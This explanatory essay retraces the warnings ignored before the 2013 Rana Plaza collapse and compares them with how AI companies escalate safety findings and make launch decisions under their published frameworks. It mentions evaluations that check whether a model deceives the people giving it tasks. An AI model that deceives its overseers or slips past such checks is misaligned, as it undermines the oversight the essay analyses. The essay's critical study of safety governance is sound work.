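# Ignored warnings before the Rana Plaza collapse, and whether AI companies overrule internal safety warnings to meet launch dates

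## Rana Plaza on 23 and 24 April 2013

Rana Plaza was a commercial building in Savar, near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. It held a market, a bank branch and five garment factories, which sewed clothes for foreign brands such as Primark and Mango. On the morning of 24 April 2013 the building collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people, most of them garment workers. It is the deadliest disaster in the garment industry's history. The day before, workers had found cracks in the pillars, an engineer had called the building unsafe, and the police had ordered everyone out, but the factories reopened the next morning.

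Companies that build advanced AI can face a similar choice when a safety test finds a problem shortly before a planned release. It is an open question whether they choose as the factory owners did. Examining it requires knowing who in the factory case knew what, at what hour, and who sent people back inside.

The fullest early account is *Broken Dreams* (2013) by Odhikar, a Bangladeshi human rights organisation. Its investigators interviewed survivors, a reporter, a shopkeeper and officials in the eight weeks after the collapse. Much of the hour-by-hour record rests on those interviews, in which people gave times from memory. No court has yet ruled on who forced whom to do what.

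### Tuesday 23 April

The basement held a car park and the office of the owner, Sohel Rana, a local leader in the youth wing of the Awami League, the party then in government. The market took up the ground floor and part of the first, next to a branch of BRAC Bank. The factories had the rest: New Wave Bottoms on the second floor, Phantom Apparels on the third, Ether Tex on the fourth, Phantom Tac on the fifth, and New Wave Style on the sixth and seventh. (This is the British way of counting, with the first floor one flight up, which is probably why some accounts put the cracks on the third floor and others on the second.)

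Work began at about eight, and within an hour and a half people on the second floor noticed cracks two inches deep in three pillars near the cutting section, in the middle of the building. Lutfar Rahman, who worked in the button section on the sixth floor, told Odhikar that he heard of the cracks at about 9:40, when the mechanic in charge sent everyone out. On the seventh floor, an official gave the same order by megaphone at 9:45. Najma Akhter, a machine operator at Phantom Apparels, one floor above the cracked pillars, remembered being told to leave at 10:20. If those times are right, people working just above the damage left more than half an hour after people at the top of the building. Workers in all three accounts were told to return after lunch. As far as the record shows, no engineer had yet inspected the pillars, so the managers had no technical basis for expecting the building to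 be usable by the afternoon.

At about 11:00 a worker telephoned Jabed Mustafa, a reporter for the daily *Jugantor*. A guard acting on the owners' orders stopped Mustafa from going up. Minutes later a local engineer, Abdur Razzak Khan, arrived, and Mustafa reached the second floor with him. There Mahmudur Rahman Taposh, a director of New Wave Bottoms, told Mustafa that journalists were not allowed, quarrelled with him and called the guards.

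Accounts differ on how strongly Khan warned about the building. In Mustafa's version, he declared it at risk and told those responsible to call in experts from the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology (BUET) and RAJUK, the capital's development authority, which controls building in and around Dhaka. According to the Associated Press report in Firstpost's *Building collapse* (2013), Khan said on a private television station after the inspection that he had told Rana to evacuate because the building was not safe. A worker who had heard about the visit told Najma Akhter the next morning that the engineer wanted the building sealed and the factories closed. These versions are compatible, since an engineer can tell an owner to clear a building and also ask for a closer examination by people with better equipment. But the request for experts implied that the final judgement on the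 pillars was still to come, and nothing in the record shows that engineers from BUET or RAJUK gave it before the building fell.

By then 25 or 30 journalists had gathered. At 11:45 Rana met them outside and took them down to his basement office. According to Mustafa, Rana told them that a crack in a pillar was not serious and should not be in the news. Mustafa replied that he had a photograph, taken with a worker's help, and that he thought the building was at great risk of collapse. Rana said the factories would close for the day and again asked for silence. By noon, at least one person, a reporter, had plainly told Rana of the danger, and by Khan's own account an engineer had too.

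After lunch the workers came back as instructed, and New Wave Style sent its people home. Lutfar Rahman remembered Taposh himself telling them to take the day off and return on the 24th, and a supervisor told Shipon Sheikh, on the seventh floor, that he had seen the cracks. According to Najma Akhter, senior staff on the third and fourth floors asked people to resume work that afternoon, but the workers were reluctant. She said the managers then granted leave but took the workers' time cards, which recorded the hours they would be paid for, to make sure everybody came back in the morning. Akhter is the only source for the detail about the time cards.

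Others besides Khan told the factories to stop. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that week that Mostafizur Rahman, a director of the industrial police, a paramilitary force for factory districts, said the factories had ignored the force's instructions. Atiqul Islam, president of the garment manufacturers' and exporters' association, said it had asked them to suspend work until a further examination "but they did not pay heed". Talukder's *12 years gone* summarises a similar allegation in the police charge sheet, that officials of the association visited the site and advised the owners to halt production until BUET's structural experts had inspected it. An inspection team also asked Rana to keep the building closed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Day after cracks were found, Bangladesh factory collapse leaves 125-plus dead*. Officials made these statements after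 the collapse, when each had a reason to say they had spoken up, but their accounts agree that officials had called for work to stop.

The bank's managers evacuated their staff after the reports of cracks, and the branch stayed shut. At least one shop stayed open, though general accounts of the disaster usually say that the shops closed too. Ali Badhshah, who sold clothes on the ground floor, told Odhikar that someone speaking for the owner had assured him the cracks posed no risk. He kept his shop open until eight that evening and came back with three employees the next day.

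According to Bangladeshi press reports, Kabir Hossain Sardar, the government's chief administrator for the subdistrict, visited the site, met the owner, Rana, and sided with him by declaring the building safe. If he did, the factory owners ended the day with two official opinions to choose between. This important point is thinly reported, and it would matter a good deal whether Sardar had engineering advice.

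Rana told the media that the building was safe and that workers should return. Prosecutors allege that he boasted it would not collapse "even in the next 100 years". They also allege that the owners of all five factories threatened their workers to make them return. According to press reports, managers at one of the factories, Ether Tex, said they would withhold a month's pay from anyone who stayed away.

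### Wednesday 24 April

Mustafa's story about the cracks and the day's leave appeared in *Jugantor* that morning. At 7:30 a man called him on Rana's behalf to complain about it. At 8:00 Rana himself called, wanting coverage of a march he was organizing against the opposition's general strike that day.

Workers were arriving by then, and some knew of the warnings. Taslima, who was eleven, had asked her mother to stay at home because of the cracks, and her mother had asked where the money would then come from. Taslima told this to The Christian Science Monitor that evening beside her mother's body. Najma Akhter had heard about the engineer's advice from her colleague but went in anyway, reasoning that the factories would not be open if there were any risk. It is sensible to trust managers' decisions in this way in most workplaces on most days.

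Others held back at the entrance. Odhikar's investigators concluded that when Rana and the factory owners heard that workers were refusing to enter, they came out and forced them inside. Ali Badhshah, who arrived at about 8:30, described seeing factory owners do this. Abdur Rahim, who worked on the fifth floor, said employees went in because a manager had told them the cracks were no cause for concern. Shipon Sheikh said that at 8:45 a production manager on the seventh floor (also called Rana, but not the owner) announced that the cracks had been fixed and the risk was over. No account describes a repair, and it's hard to see how anyone could have properly repaired two-inch cracks in load-bearing pillars overnight.

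About 600 people, 400 women and 200 men, were working on Lutfar Rahman's floor. He remembered the power failing at 8:57 and generators starting on every floor a minute later. He heard cracking from the cutting section on the west side, people ran east, and he saw the middle of the sixth floor go down. The building tilted south, and he jumped from a window onto a warehouse roof. Najma Akhter, on the third floor, first saw people from the west side running towards her and shouting. A piece of brick hit her on the head. The staircase was gone when she reached it, and she too got out through a window. Shariful Islam, a quality checker on the seventh floor, said he fell several storeys faster than a lift.

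Sources put the collapse between 8:45 and 9:00, and most of the survivors who spoke to Odhikar gave 8:58. The first fire service team reached the site at 9:08 and the nearest large hospital was admitting the injured by 9:15, so the building can't have collapsed much after 9:00. Accounts also differ on the generators. There were generators on every floor according to Lutfar Rahman, three in total according to the charge sheet, and generators on the top floor according to some press reports. The accounts agree that the power went out first, then the generators started, and then the building fell.

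The collapse trapped Rana in his basement office. His men got him out through a window, and the shopkeeper saw him climb into the car of the local member of parliament. Police caught him four or five days later at Benapole, on the Indian border. His presence in the basement suggests that he did not think the building was about to fall, though it is poor evidence of innocence, because a man can be reckless with his own life as well as other people's. He probably believed something close to what he was telling everybody else, after a day of trying to keep the contrary evidence out of the newspapers.

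Nobody knows exactly how many people were inside. The exporters' association said the five factories employed 3,122. Odhikar put the number at almost 5,000, and newspapers still use that figure. By the end of the search on 14 May, the army had recorded 2,438 people rescued alive and 1,115 bodies. That is a total of 3,553, so the association's figure is too low to include everyone caught in the collapse.

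The reported death toll has risen since 2013. Odhikar counted 1,131 in June of that year: the 1,115 bodies and 16 people who died in hospital. The most common figure since then is 1,134. Court documents in one of the criminal cases give 1,136, according to the state news agency BSS's *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026), and the legal aid group BLAST's *Update on the court cases against the owners and employers* (2025) gives 1,138. Discrepancies in the early records may explain some of the increase. For instance, 291 unidentified victims were buried in a cemetery, but the forensic laboratory had samples from 316 unidentified bodies, and the scientist in charge told investigators he did not know where the other 25 had come from.

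### Why the building fell

The second-floor pillars at Rana Plaza supported more floors than the first permit allowed. The loads were also heavier than the design assumed, and the concrete was weaker than it should have been.

In 2003 Rana and his parents signed a contract with a developer for a ten-storey building. In 2005 the developer applied to Savar municipality for permission to build six storeys. Nobody asked RAJUK, which had authority over commercial buildings there. The municipality approved the six storeys on 10 April 2006 without taking responsibility for the structural design. According to Odhikar, Rana then drove the developer off the project with threats and carried on building himself. A request for four more floors followed in 2008. Anti-corruption investigators say that municipal officials opened new files for this request that left out the contents of the earlier ones, and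 approved ten storeys (Dhaka Tribune, *Rana Plaza corruption case*, 2026). The municipality later allowed five factories into the building, which it had approved as a shopping complex.

This does not quite match what officials told reporters in the days after the collapse. An engineering official in Savar said that Rana had permission for five storeys and had added three illegally, and the police said much the same. The head of the fire service said he had added four. The difference between five and six permitted storeys may depend on whether the basement is counted. The larger disagreement is over whether the upper floors had a permit at all. They seem to have had one from an office with no power to grant it. RAJUK's chairman told Odhikar that the permission for ten storeys was illegal. He also admitted that his authority had too few staff to work in Savar and had left the area to the municipality.

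Sources disagree on the building's height. Most accounts give eight storeys, which matches the list of tenants from the ground floor to the seventh. Bappi gives nine in *13 years on, justice yet to be served*, perhaps because of the basement or because Rana had already stacked steel rods and cement on the roof for another floor. The Dhaka Tribune gives ten, which is the number the municipality approved, but the building never had that many.

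The main evidence on the concrete is an interview with Anisur Rahman, a project manager at a disaster management centre in Dhaka. He said experts who went into the ruins found that the builders had got the mix wrong. A proper mix has one sack of cement to two of sand and three of "lime" (the English text's word, which probably means coarse aggregate). The mix at Rana Plaza had less than half a sack of cement to three sacks each of the other two. By these figures, cement made up less than 8 per cent of the mix by volume, instead of about 17 per cent. Odhikar published no laboratory results with the interview, so the exact proportions deserve some caution.

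The building's architect, Massood Reza, said he had planned it for shops and offices, not factories. The plot was a filled-in pond that, according to the city planner of Savar, was zoned for housing. Rahman's rule of thumb was that a commercial building needs two or three times the strength of a residential one, and nobody had allowed for the difference. The factories brought in rows of sewing machines, as well as heavy generators because the mains supply went off at 8:30 every evening. The generators usually ran all night for overtime.

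The generators often blamed for the collapse may well have set it off, but by Rahman's account they had been shaking the building on most nights for a long time. The difference on the 24th was the condition of the pillars, which people had been looking at since the previous morning.

On 2 May police arrested Khan, the engineer who gave the warning, on a charge of negligence. A police official told the Associated Press that Khan had worked as Rana's consultant when Rana added the three floors. The police were under great public pressure to make arrests, and their accusation proves nothing by itself. If it is true, it makes his warning more credible, since he would have known better than most people what load the pillars were carrying and had every reason to keep the problem quiet. It may also have made him easier for Rana to ignore. In the same week, the government suspended Savar's mayor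 for approving the building's design. The mayor belonged to the opposition, which called the suspension political.

### The courts

Thirteen years later, no court has given judgment on the deaths. Forty-one people, including Rana, were charged with murder in July 2016. Several of them went to the High Court, which halted the trial, and the first witness did not testify until 31 January 2022. In January 2024 the Supreme Court's Appellate Division directed the trial court to finish within six months, but it did not. *Thirteen years on, justice remains elusive over deadly Rana Plaza collapse* (Khan, 2026) reports that the court had heard 145 of 594 listed witnesses by April 2026. Talukder gave a higher figure, 167, a year earlier. That looks like a mistake, because BLAST counted 93 in the same month, and adding the 51 witnesses who have testified since the case moved to a new court gives 144,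 close to the 2026 count.

The pace has picked up since the move, and in April a prosecutor hoped for a verdict within the year. One obstacle is the officer who led the investigation. He had ignored every summons for 18 months, according to BSS's *Key investigator's prolonged absence delays Rana Plaza murder case trial* (2026). Rana remains in jail. His lawyer asks who will give him back the 13 years if the court acquits him, and that is a fair complaint about the trial, whatever one thinks of the client. (The Sohel Rana whom a court sentenced for an unrelated murder in 2026 is a different man.)

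The case over building code violations has 18 accused, and no witnesses have testified. A third case, about corruption in the building's approval, has come closest to a verdict. It has eight remaining accused, including Rana, the former mayor and several municipal engineers, and the court has heard 19 of 20 prosecution witnesses. The judge was due to give his verdict on 16 August 2026, postponed it to 1 September, and on that day sent the case back for fresh arguments on 6 October. Daily Observer's *Rana plaza graft verdict deffered again* (2026) gave 6 October as the date for the verdict too. There seem to be no later reports of a judgment.

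Rana's only conviction in these cases came in 2017, when a court sentenced him to three years for failing to declare his wealth. The eleven labour law cases that factory inspectors brought against the owners and employers have made the least progress. When BLAST looked for them in 2025, four were waiting on arrest warrants, three had supposedly been transferred to another court that had no record of them, and four were missing from the register.

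The permits, the cracks, the evacuation and the return to work are therefore about as well established as they can be without a court judgment. The threats, the boast and the claims about who forced whom are still allegations, some supported by several witnesses and some by only one.

### The question for AI companies

The AI companies in this comparison are those that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People in the field also call them labs. A *launch* is the release of a model or feature to users outside the company. Before a launch, and often after it, staff or outside testers run *evaluations* to test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it deceives the people who give it tasks. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests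 for and what it will do when a model has them. A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks.

A bad evaluation result is the closest thing these companies have to a crack in a pillar, though the comparison is loose. Cracked pillars threaten the people under them within hours or days, and anyone can see the cracks. A worrying test score may point to a harm that is months away or never comes, and that would fall mostly on people outside the company. Interpreting the score usually takes a specialist, and specialists disagree. Still, the same questions apply to an AI launch as to that Wednesday morning in Savar: did somebody say that people could get hurt, did the message reach those who could have stopped the work, and did they go ahead because of the date?

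## What makes a finding a warning

A *finding* is an observation or test result that bears on safety, such as a crack in a pillar or a model's score on a danger test. It becomes a *warning* when somebody passes it on and says that people may get hurt unless something stops or changes.

That definition covers both a worker who says the floor feels wrong and an engineer who points to a pillar. Blaming someone for ignoring a warning requires a stricter standard. Four features seem to matter most: the warning is specific about what is wrong, comes from a source competent to judge, includes an action to take, and reaches someone who can take that action.

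The inspection at Rana Plaza mostly passes this test. The finding was specific about the place and size of the cracks but vague about time. The engineer, Khan, called the building "vulnerable", according to Odhikar, but he doesn't say in any of the accounts how likely a collapse was or how soon it might come, so an owner who wanted to believe he had weeks still could.

Al Arabiya's *Bangladeshi engineer arrested in building collapse* (2013) reports that Khan was a former engineer at Jahangirnagar University, near Savar, and that local media said Rana himself had called him in. If Rana did, he can't easily claim afterwards that Khan's opinion didn't count. Khan knew the limits of a quick visit and said he had asked government engineers to examine the building further. So he recommended two actions, clearing the building and bringing in experts, to the owner, who could have taken both.

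### False alarms

Concrete cracks all the time and usually nothing happens, so not every crack can be treated as a warning. *Bangladesh Building Collapse Due to Shoddy Construction* (Than, 2013) quotes Ben Fischetti, of a Californian engineering firm, who made this point two days after the collapse. He said that there are two kinds of concrete, the kind that has cracked and the kind that hasn't cracked yet, and that cracks are generally no cause for concern unless they are visibly moving or seem excessive. But when concrete without reinforcing steel cracks, he said, "you better run". Another engineer suspected from photographs that Rana Plaza had too little steel, but the people looking at the pillars on 23 April had no easy way to check.

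Inspections after the collapse give an idea of how often a defect means real danger. The Accord, an inspection programme set up by clothing brands and trade unions, found hazards in all 1,106 factories it visited, more than 80,000 in total, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord completes inspections in 1,106 factories* (2014). In 17 of the factories, or 1.5 per cent, the structure fell below an acceptable level of safety and the Accord recommended evacuation. Another 110 had structural problems that the owners could fix without closing, according to The World's *More than 80,000 safety issues identified at Bangladesh factories* (2016). Across all the inspection programmes, 37 of 3,660 factories closed, about 1 per cent, according to Danwatch's *37 clothing factories closed after inspections in Bangladesh* (2015).

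Calling a randomly chosen garment factory unsafe to enter would therefore have been wrong about 98 times in 100, but cracked pillars are much stronger evidence than a random pick. *Survey highlights flaws at Bangladesh garment factories* (Nessman, 2013) describes a building where university engineers found structural cracks in two columns and a heavy generator on the roof. They recommended sealing every floor above the ground floor pending a fuller assessment, and the head of their department told the owners it would be safer to demolish the building. The findings resemble those at Rana Plaza, and the advice resembles Khan's, but the engineers gave it after the disaster, when nobody wanted to miss another crack.

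Razzaq Plaza is a better example of a false alarm. The eight-storey building stood opposite the ruins of Rana Plaza and held 287 shops and two garment factories with about 5,000 workers. In late June 2013 a television channel reported cracks there, and the local administration sealed the building. Officials then spent a morning inspecting the floors. They found cracks only in a brick canteen on the roof, according to Risingbd's *Razzak Plaza at Savar sealed off for cracks* (2013). The subdistrict's chief administrator, Kamrul Hasan Molla, kept the building shut anyway until engineers from BUET, the engineering university, could clear it. "We just cannot take any risk after the horrible Rana Plaza tragedy," he told the news agency AFP, whose story Kenya's Capital FM carried.

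Shop owners and workers blocked the highway to demand access, and some of them beat up the channel's reporter. One of the building's three owners said it had no cracks and blamed "motivated news". Rana had reacted to the press in much the same way in April, so an owner's bluster is little help in telling a dangerous building from a sound one, and the location of the cracks is far more useful.

Authorities also closed plants other than Razzaq Plaza as a precaution. They had shut at least 20 garment plants since April, and 17 had reopened by late June after university engineers cleared them, according to the same AFP story.

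Alarms can also lead to injuries. After a magnitude 5.7 earthquake shook Bangladesh on 21 November 2025, about 80 workers at one group of factories went to hospital following a panicked rush to get out. Inspectors came three days later and saw no structural distress in the buildings, according to the *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) of the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the Accord's work in 2020. At another factory, 27 people were hurt on the way out, and that building had no visible damage either. Inspectors did find cracks elsewhere, mostly in brick walls, though one building had several beneath its slabs and beams. The council did not recommend evacuating any factory that month.

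### Judging a decision after the fact

These false alarms are hard to keep in mind when thinking about Rana Plaza, because everybody knows the building collapsed. Psychologists have described two ways that knowing the outcome distorts judgement. *Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more likely than it looked beforehand. *Outcome bias* makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when the person judging it knows the exact odds.

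*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. Those who were told no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

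The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. If they thought the British had won, they gave more weight to a line about officers learning caution after some sharp reverses. Asking students to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, they tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, they guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points.

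Hindsight bias is probably weaker in general than those figures suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failures. Fischhoff allowed that a higher estimate after the event can be legitimate, since people may learn something from the outcome about how such events go.

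In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge a decision by its outcome even when they know the odds. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 per cent of patients. His doctor went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Near the end of the study, the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

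Twenty students is a tiny sample, but the result has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication with 692 people, each shown only one version of a case, that found a larger effect than the original.

One safeguard against hindsight is to look at what people did before they knew the outcome. The bank at Rana Plaza closed its branch on 23 April, at its own expense and before anyone was hurt. That decision is better evidence that the danger was visible at the time than anything officials said after the collapse.

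### How likely is likely enough

A fair test of the decision to reopen uses only what the owners could have known that morning. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the cost of stopping. Going ahead carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Stopping costs *C* for certain and, if it works, prevents the loss. Stopping is therefore the better choice on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as

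*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that closing Rana Plaza for a proper examination would have cost $200,000 and that a collapse would kill 1,000 people. Someone who values a life at $10,000 puts the loss at $10 million and should close the building if the chance of collapse is above 2 per cent. At $1 million a life, the loss is $1 billion and the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

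This largely answers the objection about false alarms. If a 2 per cent risk of collapse justifies closure, it is worth closing 50 buildings to save one, and the other 49 closures will look like mistakes. At a threshold of 0.02 per cent, 4,999 of every 5,000 closures will look like mistakes. So the fact that 17 of 20 or so plants reopened in 2013 does not show that officials were too cautious. If anything, so few false alarms suggest that officials were closing only the most alarming buildings.

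The cracks at Rana Plaza almost certainly put the chance of collapse above 2 per cent, given that three pillars were badly cracked and an engineer wanted everyone out, though hindsight tends to inflate such estimates. There is no real doubt that the chance was above 0.02 per cent. Only an owner who put a very low value on his workers' lives, or who didn't do the calculation, could defend reopening.

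The simple rule ignores the fact that workers bore most of the harm from the collapse, while a closure would have cost mainly the owners. Many people would also refuse to put a price on a life, or would say that nobody should face a serious risk of death to fill an order of trousers without knowing about the risk and accepting it. The rule doesn't count people who get hurt in an evacuation, or those who stay put next time because earlier alarms were false.

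It also treats the choice as all or nothing, when the owners could have had the building inspected before deciding. If keeping it empty for a short inspection costs a tenth as much as a full closure, the thresholds for doing so drop to 0.2 and 0.002 per cent.

Finally, someone has to provide an estimate of *p*, and nobody at Rana Plaza did. A specific warning from a competent source helps the decision-maker estimate *p*, and a named action lets them work out *C*. Without these, they have to guess, and people who are guessing tend to favour what they had already planned to do.

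### Warnings in AI companies

The warnings that people raise about AI models vary a lot in how many of the four features they have.

| Warning | Specific | Competent source | Names an action | Reaches someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana Plaza inspection | On place and size, not on time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed evaluation | Yes | Usually | Only if the company has tied a step to the result | Usually |
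| Tester's unease | No | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Complaint that testing was too short | About the process, not the model | Usually | Yes, more time | Often, but late |
| Forecast about future models | Seldom | Disputed | Often, and a sweeping one | Sometimes, often through the press |

A failed evaluation produces a score but doesn't specify what action to take. A safety framework can supply the action if the company has written down in advance what it will do for each result.

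Passing an evaluation does not rule out failures in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. These findings reached people who could stop the work, and the company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents.

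A tester's unease is harder to handle, because a manager can't tell from it what needs fixing or how long that would take. Experienced people often notice that something is off before they can say what it is. Some testers had doubts of this kind about a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The sensible response is usually to give the tester a few days to turn the feeling into a finding, since an inspection that short needs the least evidence to justify it.

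Someone who complains that testing was too short is claiming that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. This complaint resembles Khan's request for experts from BUET. It is easy to dismiss because there is no bad result to point to, but the lack of time may be why there is none.

General complaints about a company's priorities are even weaker as warnings. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on long-term risks, wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That remark doesn't mention a model, a test or an action. A related complaint is much easier to check. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) includes both complaints.

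The decision rule is harder to apply to forecasts about future models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if there is "a decent chance" of superintelligence causing human extinction, developers should wait until they can build it without doing so. The arithmetic supports this, because when everybody would die, *C* / *L* is close to zero and a decent chance is far above it. But the same arithmetic would justify stopping for almost any story that ends in extinction, however flimsy, so the argument depends on whether the estimate of *p* is credible. Competent people disagree widely about that estimate, and nobody can check it by inspection, as they could a pillar at Rana Plaza.

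### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. The company withheld the full model, citing the danger of misuse, but let a few news outlets try a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the full model, and the feared harm did not follow.

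The company reopened the matter in 2025. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explained that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view it made sense to treat the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and this was how it had treated GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress and prefers *iterative deployment*, which means releasing systems and learning from how people use them. (The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the passage with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so OpenAI seems to have reworded it at some point.)

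Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, objected publicly. Nolan reports that he said none of OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 had rested on a belief in sudden jumps. He said the company was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for doing so. He objected most to the burden of proof he saw in the new text, under which people who raise concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts.

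OpenAI argues that the reasoning in 2019 was wrong, and bad reasoning is fair to criticise whatever the outcome. This is a slightly better argument than saying only that nothing bad happened, which would be outcome bias. The dispute is therefore about what people at OpenAI believed in 2019. Brundage was in those discussions, and his account fits the staged release at least as well as the company's does.

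Jack Clark, who also worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, conceded five years later that AI forecasting resembles financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right, according to Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*. By then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. In an excerpt in *gpt2 five years on*, Clark says he has also come to prefer policies that would be good in any future over a "confident bet" on one. OpenAI had already reported, in *language model safety and misuse*, that misuse of its later models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

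The forecast was off in its timing and probably in its details, but the decision may still have been sound. Delaying a rather weak text generator by some months did little harm, and with *C* that low, even a small chance of serious misuse would justify the delay. The greater harm may have been to the company's credibility, since people who thought it was raising a false alarm in 2019 had a reason to discount the next warning.

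A warning that was not followed by harm was mistaken if the finding behind it was false, or if the evidence available at the time put the chance of harm below the threshold. The absence of harm in a single case can't settle either question, but a run of cases provides better evidence. If someone gives 50 separate warnings, each correctly putting the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, there is still a 36 per cent chance that no disaster occurs. If each warning put the chance at 10 per cent and the estimates were right, 50 cases without a disaster would have a probability of about half a per cent, so after such a run it would be reasonable to stop trusting the source's numbers.

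## Who has the authority to stop

Several people wanted work at Rana Plaza to stop, but they had very different amounts of power to stop it. Anyone can *advise* a halt, and the listener can refuse. Someone whose position entitles them to obedience, such as a manager or a police officer, can *order* one. *Enforcing* a halt means making it happen even if others object, by locking a door, cutting the power or standing guard. An order may achieve no more than advice if nobody enforces it. *Authority to stop* means the recognised power to order a halt to work or to a launch.

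Khan, the engineer, could only advise, and the exporters' association could only ask. The industrial police had more power. Their director spoke of instructions, which sound like orders, and police have the officers to enforce an order. But there is no record of officers at the entrance on Wednesday morning to turn workers away.

The subdistrict's chief administrator, who reportedly declared Rana Plaza safe, could probably have closed it. Two months later, the holder of the same office kept Razzaq Plaza shut despite the protests, on much weaker evidence than Khan's. The office seems unlikely to have gained this power between April and June. But closing a building in April would have meant opposing a local politician from the governing party, while by June an official who did so could expect public support.

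Rana controlled the building and the factory owners controlled their own floors, so they could order a halt and enforce it. On Tuesday morning the factory owners stopped work, and the bank's managers did the same at their branch.

The halt on Tuesday worked, but the decision to end it was a failure, and nobody outside the building had to approve it. At Razzaq Plaza, the university's engineers had to approve the reopening, so the owners couldn't reopen by complaining. The power to decide when work resumes may matter more than the power to stop it, because stopping for an afternoon causes little disruption and most people will agree to it.

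### How a concern moves up an AI company

*Escalation* means passing a concern upward to someone with more authority. In an AI company, a concern usually goes from the evaluator who sees a worrying result to a safety lead, then to a review group, the chief executive and finally the board of directors. The companies describe the upper part of this route in their safety frameworks.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | What outsiders learn |
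|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Test results and reasons for the launch, with redactions |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit power, but board and trustees must approve some cases | A redacted risk report every three to six months |
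| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Staff who assess the remaining risk | "The appropriate governance function" | Not spelled out in the procedure | Governments may hear of serious unmitigated risks |

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on every covered model before launch and compile a report of the results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. Staff must therefore report a bad score to their superiors, but a tester's unease is reported only if somebody thinks it worth writing down.

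The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the group to keep these recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

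All of this is advice. The final decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". A clause like that sensibly prevents a committee from blocking a launch just by failing to meet. But the clause has no deadline or emergency condition, so it also allows the chief executive to go ahead before the group has given an opinion.

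The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee oversees major model releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request a delay until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also have an oversight role for models sold in the European Union, according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

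Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can proceed. The procedure doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree. If both must approve, the officer has something close to a veto, although the chief executive is presumably the officer's boss.

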